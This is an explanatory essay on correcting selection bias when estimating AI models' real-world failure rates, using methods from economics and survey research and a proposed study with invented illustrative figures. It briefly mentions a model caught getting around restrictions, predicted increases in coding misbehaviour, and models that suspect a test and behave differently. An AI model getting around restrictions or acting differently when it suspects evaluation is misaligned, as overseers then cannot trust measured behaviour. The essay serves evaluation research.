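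OpenAI dealt with this by comparing a simulation of GPT-5.6 with a simulation of GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both would largely cancel. The comparison predicted that GPT-5.6 would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behavior. But it never completed the fifth step for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much to compare the April forecasts fairly with real use. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the attention to real traffic, arguing that hateful outputs matter little if they are rare in practice. That argument is weaker for help with a weapon, because a single success can do great harm.

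For internal coding work, the GPT-5.6 replays predicted more serious misbehavior than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its employees began using the model. Other developers have also published rates from real use. Anthropic, for instance, reported how often its monitoring caught Claude Mythos Preview getting around restrictions, but developers can measure a rate this way only once a model is in use.

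OpenAI's September system card for GPT-6 Astra went back to testing for disallowed content with hard prompts alone, and it used deployment simulation only for OpenAI employees' coding tasks. The safety section of *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, also has a heading for challenging prompts but none for representative ones. Astra's card shows that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests and on OpenAI's own programming work, but it includes no forecast of how often an ordinary ChatGPT user would get a harassing or deceptive reply.

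## Statistical corrections and better study designs

When a model declines a request, the request usually stays in the log. An evaluator can give it to the same model again with no way to decline, and see what the model would have done. Economists can rarely do this. Heckman, for example, could only infer what women without jobs would have earned. With AI models, an evaluator can usually measure the failure rate even in situations that the model avoided or that a router sent elsewhere. It is harder to learn how situations reach the model, because that depends on what users choose to ask, how often rare circumstances arise, and what the developer later changes.

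In List's covariance formula, then, an evaluator can usually measure *b* but often has to guess *P*. The methods below differ mainly in how much they assume about *P*.

### Weighting

Weighting is the simplest correction when an evaluator knows how common each kind of situation is in use. The estimated deployed rate is

share₁ × failure rate₁ + share₂ × failure rate₂ + …

Suppose a developer's software can pick out the riskiest 1% of traffic. An evaluator tests the model on 1,000 prompts from that 1% and finds 50 failures, then tests it on 1,000 prompts from the other 99% and finds one. The unweighted failure rate is 51 in 2,000, or 2.55%. The estimate weighted by share of traffic is 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or 0.149%.

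Oversampling risky prompts doesn't necessarily make the overall estimate more precise. Two thirds of the 0.149% comes from the single failure on an ordinary prompt. The estimate would have been 0.05% with no failures on ordinary prompts and 0.248% with two. If the measured rates are the true ones, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 0.099 percentage points. A plain random sample of 2,000 prompts would have had a slightly smaller standard error, 0.086 points. Oversampling helps when nearly all the failures are in the risky traffic. If the model failed on only one ordinary prompt in 100,000, the standard error would be 0.012 points with the split sample and 0.050 points with the plain random sample.

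The same idea works when every case has its own chance of getting into the data. In Guerdan and colleagues' method for human ratings, the weight is

ω / π

where ω is how many times more common a case is in the target population than in the sample, and π is the chance that a rater completes the rating. A kind of conversation that is twice as common in use as in the sample, and that only a quarter of raters finish, gets a weight of 8. Guerdan and colleagues warn that weighting alone gives very noisy estimates when some of these chances are small. A rating that had one chance in 1,000 of existing counts a thousand times, so one careless rater can change the result. They consider this a particular problem for text, because conversations can differ in so many ways.

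Weighting assumes that the tested cases of each kind of situation are typical of that kind in use. It also requires every kind to have some chance of appearing in the test, since weights can't correct for a kind with no results. Deployment simulation largely avoids the need for weights by sampling prompts from real traffic.

### Bounds on what nobody can inspect

Weighting fails when part of the traffic is closed to the evaluator. Suppose contracts with business customers keep a developer from inspecting 40% of its conversations, and the model fails in 2% of the rest. If *h* is the unknown failure rate in the hidden conversations, the overall rate is

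0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × *h*

Since *h* must lie between 0 and 100%, the overall rate lies between 1.2% and 41.2%. This range requires no assumption about why some conversations are hidden. Its width always equals the hidden share, so inspecting more visible conversations would make the 2% estimate more precise but would not narrow the range.

Assumptions can narrow the range, but the evaluator has to defend them with something other than the data. If business customers set harder tasks, the model probably fails at least as often for them, which raises the lower limit to 2%. If it fails at most three times as often for them, the upper limit drops to 3.6%. New information is better than either assumption. A customer could run the developer's grading software on its own conversations and report only the totals. If customers who account for half of the hidden traffic did this and found a 4% failure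 rate, the range would shrink to between 2% and 22%.

### Heckman's correction in two steps

Some situations never enter any log because the user decided not to ask, so an evaluator can't rerun them. Heckman's estimator is meant to use the pattern of who asks to infer what is missing. It relies on the inverse Mills ratio, λ, which is large when few people ask and falls to zero when everyone does.

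In the first step, the analyst uses data on everybody, including those who stayed out, to estimate each person's chance of entering, and converts that chance into λ. In the second step, the analyst looks only at those who entered and estimates how their outcomes vary with λ, along with anything else that affects the outcome. In its simplest form, the second step fits

average outcome of those who enter = average for everyone + ρσ × λ

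where ρ and σ are the correlation and standard deviation from List's bell-curve formula. The fitted line gives both unknowns, ρσ and the average for everyone.

For example, suppose a shop's customers can ask an AI model or wait for a member of staff, and graders score the harm in each of the model's conversations from 0 to 10. The shop randomly varies the waiting time. When the wait is short, 10% of customers ask the model, the average score is 3.75 and λ is 1.75. When the wait is long, 50% ask the model, the average score is 2.80 and λ is 0.80. The score and λ both fall by 0.95, so ρσ is 1, and the average score if every customer asked the model would be 2.80 − 0.80, or 2.0. The customers who use the model even when the wait is short have problems that it handles unusually badly.

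With a single waiting time, the shop would have one average and one value of λ, and any value of ρσ would fit. Comparing different kinds of customer wouldn't solve this, because if people with late orders ask the model more often and also have harder problems, the analyst can't tell how much of any difference in scores comes from selection and how much from the late orders. The estimator needs something that shifts entry without changing behavior. Without it, the answer depends entirely on the assumption that everything follows a bell curve. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) describes the same requirement for surveys, where randomly varied payments can change how many people respond without changing their answers.

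Waiting time may not meet the requirement, because a customer who faces an hour's wait may write to the model more angrily, and the model may respond worse. Even with a perfect shifter, going from 50% of customers to all of them requires extrapolating along an assumed curve. This is risky for rare failures, which don't follow a bell curve.

### A survey with the answers attached

Analysts can rarely check whether such corrections work, because they don't observe the people who did not take part. Norway's national statistical agency ran a survey that allowed this check. It asked a random sample of adults about work after the March 2020 lockdown and randomly varied the payment for taking part. The agency also linked the sample to government records, which cover people whether or not they answer surveys.

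Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2026), in *Selection in Surveys*, found large differences between the records of people who answered and those who didn't. The differences persisted after the researchers adjusted for recorded characteristics, and nobody could have detected them from the survey alone. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, a research center at the University of Chicago, higher payments increased both participation and bias. The extra respondents made the sample less like the population, even though a higher response rate is usually a sign of a better survey.

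Dutz and colleagues then applied a range of existing corrections, but the resulting estimates or bounds were either wide or far from the truth. Some common reweighting methods made the bias worse. Reweighting could also worsen the bias for a model that declines most legal questions. If the model accepts only the easiest ones and rarely fails on them, giving legal questions more weight would lower an estimated failure rate that was already too low.

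To find out why the corrections failed, Dutz and colleagues looked at what brought people into the survey. Payments and reminder emails changed the mix of participants in opposite directions. Heckman's model can't account for this because it ranks everyone on a single scale of inclination to enter, so anything that raises participation, whether money or an email, should bring in the next people on the scale. Dutz and colleagues used a model with two scales, which allows for both people who never notice the invitation and people who see it and decline. Its results were narrower and closer to the truth.

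Situations can likewise fail to reach an AI model because the user may not think of asking or because the model may decline. Advertising the model more widely could bring in very different requests from training it to refuse less, so a correction based on one change might be badly wrong for the other. The Norwegian study covers only one survey in one country, but its comparison with official records makes it unusually strong evidence against trusting a correction merely because it is standard.

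Randomly varying the payment people are offered to respond can also reveal selection without official records. Because the groups are assigned at random, their average answers should be the same unless the payment changed who responded or what they said. Dutz and colleagues found large differences between the groups' answers. Equal averages would have been less informative, since the same people might have declined at every payment level.

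### List's three reporting practices

List is doubtful that better corrections will solve the problem. He points out that economists dealt with people choosing their own treatments by randomizing the treatment, not by perfecting Heckman's estimator. He would likewise prefer a natural field experiment to any adjustment afterward. When that is impossible, he recommends three reporting practices.

The easiest step is to publish a selection table, which compares a study's participants with the population the study is meant to describe and states what share of those invited took part. A developer could publish a similar table for a safety test, comparing its prompts with real traffic by topic, length, number of turns and tools available. If 4% of the test conversations but 30% of the real ones ran past ten turns, readers would know to be careful. According to List, similar averages in the two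 groups are necessary but not sufficient, because the bias may come entirely from something nobody recorded.

He also suggests randomizing something that affects participation, such as the fee or the wording of the invitation, and cites the Norwegian study as an example. For an AI product, the developer could vary how prominently a website displays the chat window. If the failure rate changes with the share of visitors who use it, selection is probably affecting the rate.

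The last practice is sensitivity reporting, which means showing how the conclusion changes under different assumptions about selection. List would use the bell-curve formula with a range of values for ρ. For failure rates, it is simpler to vary how many times more often the model fails in the hidden situations than in the visible ones. With 40% of traffic hidden and a 2% failure rate in the rest, the overall rate is 2% if the model fails equally often in the hidden traffic, 3.6% if it fails three times as often there, and 9.2% if it fails ten times as often. If the developer's limit for release is 5%, the model exceeds it when the hidden failure rate is more than 4.75 times the visible one. People can then argue about whether a hidden rate five times as high is plausible, which is more useful than arguing about whether the test was "representative."

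### How much hidden selection would change the answer

Andrews and Oster (2019), in *A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias*, use the recorded differences between a study and its target population to judge how much the unrecorded ones might matter. Their approximation applies to the effect of a treatment:

total bias ≈ Ψ × bias from recorded traits

Ψ = 1 + Cov(effect, unrecorded reasons for entry) / Cov(effect, recorded reasons for entry)

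If the unrecorded reasons for entry are unrelated to the effect, Ψ is 1 and adjusting for recorded traits is enough. If they matter as much as the recorded ones and in the same direction, Ψ is 2. A value below −1 means the unrecorded reasons work in the opposite direction and matter more than twice as much as the recorded ones.

Andrews and Oster apply this to an experiment at a Chinese call center, where about half the workers volunteered to work from home and the experiment randomly selected which eligible volunteers did so. The volunteers had longer commutes than the whole workforce (112 minutes against 97), and more of them had children (20% against 16%). Working from home raised the study's measure of job performance by 0.271. Adjusting for the recorded differences raised the estimate to 0.289, and a Ψ of 2 would raise it to 0.309. The true effect on the whole workforce would be zero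 only if Ψ were −14.7. Hidden differences that strong seem unlikely, since commuting time and children are among the main reasons for wanting to work from home.

A developer could use the method after trying a new safety instruction on customers who volunteered. Suppose the instruction reduces failures by 3 percentage points among volunteers, and by 2.5 after adjusting for the recorded differences between volunteers and other customers. The recorded differences then cause 0.5 points of bias. For the instruction to have no effect on customers in general, the total bias would have to be 3 points, which means Ψ would have to be 6. The unrecorded differences would have to cause the other 2.5 points, five times as much bias as the recorded ones.

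A large Ψ is reassuring only if the recorded traits are relevant. If the developer had recorded only the customers' time zones, the adjustment would be close to zero and the required Ψ would be very large, whatever the hidden differences were. The approximation also assumes that traits affect the chance of entry only weakly. That may be reasonable for customers who volunteer for a trial, but whether a model refuses often depends strongly on what the request contains.

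### A forced arm and a choice arm

All these methods try to correct for selection after it has happened. Gaines and Kuklinski (2011), in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self-Selection*, propose measuring selection within the experiment. They randomly assign some participants to an ordinary experiment, where participants must take the treatment they are given, and the rest to an arm where they choose. Medical researchers use similar designs, called patient preference trials, because a treatment may work differently for patients who want it.

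Suppose researchers want to know how watching partisan news affects trust in government, measured from 0 to 100. The alternative is a cooking show, and half of the participants who are allowed to choose pick the news.

| Arm | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Must watch cooking | 50 |
| Must watch news | 44 |
| May choose | 49 |

The forced arms give an average effect of −6. In the choice arm, the people who picked cooking have the same average trust as similar people in the forced cooking arm, so the one-point difference between the choice arm (49) and the forced cooking arm (50) must come from the half who picked the news. The effect on them is −1 / 0.5, or −2. The people who avoided the news account for the five-point difference between the choice arm and the forced news arm (44), so the effect on them would have been −5 / 0.5, or −10. An experiment with only forced arms would give the right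 average effect but greatly overstate the effect on people who choose the news.

The political scientists Arceneaux and Johnson found this kind of pattern in the experiments for their 2013 book *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* In some of the experiments, participants could change channels with a remote control. Having this choice weakened the influence of partisan news, partly because fewer people watched it and partly because the people most easily swayed by it were also the most likely to avoid it. Good Authority's *The importance of selective exposure* describes one experiment with the program *Hannity & Colmes*. Participants who could choose what to watch did not end up less trusting of government, because the people the program might have put off mostly didn't watch it. But both those who chose the program and those who had to watch it ended up less sure that they could affect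 politics.

The subtraction makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by the share who choose the treatment also magnifies the chance error. An example on GitHub, from software for Gaines and Kuklinski's method, estimates effects on how Republicans rated Barack Obama. The standard error is 5.1 points for the average effect but 13.1 for the effect on people who would choose the treatment.

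### More options and different alternatives

With three or more options, subtraction doesn't give a single answer. If some people would choose one news channel, some a rival channel and some a cooking show, the choice arm doesn't show how the rival channel's viewers would have reacted to the first channel. In *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials*, Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues (2019) calculate bounds for this case. They also ask all participants at the start what they would choose, which narrows the bounds.

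In June 2014 they tried this on 3,023 American adults, using clips from a news program that agreed with the participant's party, one that opposed it, and entertainment shows. Participants in the choice arm did not always choose what they had said they would watch. Of those who had said entertainment, 91% chose it, compared with 78% of those who had said the opposing side's news.

The gap affected the conclusions. Under the assumption that people would watch what they said they would, the estimates showed that the opposing side's news gave even those who would choose it a worse opinion of what they had watched than entertainment did. Without that assumption, the bounds on the effect were centered on zero. Knox and colleagues then let the average reactions of people who say they would choose a program differ by varying amounts from those of people who do choose it. Allowing a difference of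 just 0.03 on an index from 0 to 1 made the effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. An evaluator who asks a model which tasks it would decline, instead of letting it decline them, makes the same risky assumption that stated choices match actual ones.

De Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Persuading the Enemy*, used the combined design to test whether partisan media polarize people or merely attract people who are already polarized. They found that partisan media can polarize both regular viewers and people who would otherwise have avoided them. The forced result can therefore be relevant even for people who would avoid a program, because it describes what would happen if they came across it by accident.

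Results from a choice arm also depend on the alternative offered. *When Audiences Can Tune Out* (Srinivasan, 2025) shows that a more attractive alternative draws more people away from the treatment, and that this can reverse a conclusion about which group the treatment affects more. Similarly, a model that can choose between answering an angry customer and doing something else might leave the customer more often if the alternative were an interesting programming problem than if it were an empty conversation.

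Srinivasan avoids the problem by asking participants for the lowest payment they would accept to watch an advertisement. The experimenter draws a payment at random, and anyone who asked for less takes part and receives the drawn amount. Since a participant's answer affects whether they take part but not how much they get, participants do best by answering honestly. In a test with 883 people, an advertisement for gun control had little effect on average, but it made those most willing to watch consider the issue more important. The method can't measure the effect on people who want more than the payment on offer, and it isn't clear what payment would mean to a model.

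### Working out what a model avoids

The same subtraction works for a failure rate if the choice arm lets a model decline some situations. Take the shop's 14% failure rate in a forced test, but now suppose that the model decides which problems to accept. In the choice arm it accepts 57.5% of them and fails on 6.1% of those. If *a* is its failure rate on the problems it avoids, then

14% = 0.575 × 6.1% + 0.425 × *a*

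so *a* is (14 − 3.5) / 0.425, or about 24.7%. The model fails on the problems it avoids four times as often as on those it accepts.

This calculation assumes that a treatment has the same result whether people choose it or have to take it, which Knox and colleagues call the assumption of no design effect. The assumption may have failed for Lazear and colleagues' dictators, because those who stayed gave less, although the order of the games could also explain this. A model can start each run with no memory of the last one, so an evaluator can test the assumption directly by forcing the model to handle the same problems it had accepted.

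Suppose the model, when forced to attempt every problem, fails on 9% of the ones it would not have avoided, instead of 6.1%. Having an exit then improves the model's behavior even when it doesn't leave, and the true forced rate on the avoided problems is (14 − 0.575 × 9) / 0.425, or 20.8%. The subtraction would have attributed part of that improvement to selection. The evaluator could instead rerun the avoided problems without an exit, so the subtraction is most useful to outsiders who have only the totals.

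### A proposed study of one model

The following proposal combines these designs, and its results are invented. The shop takes 4,000 recent problems from its records, 1,000 of each of its four kinds, including those that the deployed model declined. It replays each problem offline in four arms. Customers never see the replies, because making a model answer someone who is threatening to sue could do real damage.

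In the forced arm, the model has no way to hand the conversation over. It can still refuse in words, so the evaluator counts refusals separately and reports a range. If the model fails in 14% of runs and refuses in another 3%, its failure rate with no refusals would be between 14% and 17%. The results below assume it never refuses.

In the choice arm, the model can pass the conversation to staff exactly as it can in the product, and doing so actually ends its part. This matters because models can notice when leaving has no effect, as some did in Ensign and colleagues' experiment.

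Two incentive arms vary how easy the exit is to use. In one, the model can hand over with a single command, and in the other it has to fill in a long form. Moving the exit up or down a list of tools might also work, because the order of options strongly affected some models' choices in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Whatever the evaluator varies should change how often the model leaves but not what it does when it stays. Order-tracking problems provide a partial check because the model nearly always accepts them. If it fails more of them when leaving requires the long form, the form is affecting its behavior on the task as well as its choice to stay or leave.

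| Arm | Problems accepted | Failure rate on those | Failures in 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | 100% | 14.0% | 560 |
| Exit with a long form | 75% | 9.5% | 286 |
| Exit as in the product | 57.5% | 6.1% | 140 |
| Exit with one command | 40% | 3.8% | 60 |

From these results, the shop could predict that changing the exit to a single command would prevent 80 of the 140 failures but send 700 more problems to staff. Neither the forced test nor the current product's logs could have provided that estimate.

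The incentive arms would also show how well Heckman's correction works for this model, because the forced arm provides the true answer, as government records did in Norway. A line drawn through the results for the one-command exit and the ordinary exit gives an estimate of 11.7% for all problems. Using the ordinary exit and the long form instead gives 15.2%. Both estimates are much closer to the true rate of 14% than the 6.1% in the logs is, but they differ by 3.5 points even without chance error, because the failure rates don't follow the assumed curve.

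That check would be useful for studying customers' own decisions about whether to ask, which nobody can replay. The shop could randomly show some visitors a large chat window and others a small link, then compare the problems each group writes in about. It couldn't force the remaining visitors to write, so it would still need either a statistical correction or a range of estimates. To compare several models, it could add a small random assignment of models to customers, as in Jin and Syrgkanis's design.

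The forced arm is the most likely to make the model suspect a test, because the product normally has an exit and this version doesn't. The evaluator should measure evaluation awareness separately in each arm. If the model's reasoning mentions a possible test in 20% of forced runs but only 2% of the others, part of the difference between 14% and 6.1% may come from suspicion instead of selection. Leaving the exit visible but marking it as temporarily out of service might reduce suspicion, if the real product sometimes displays the same notice.
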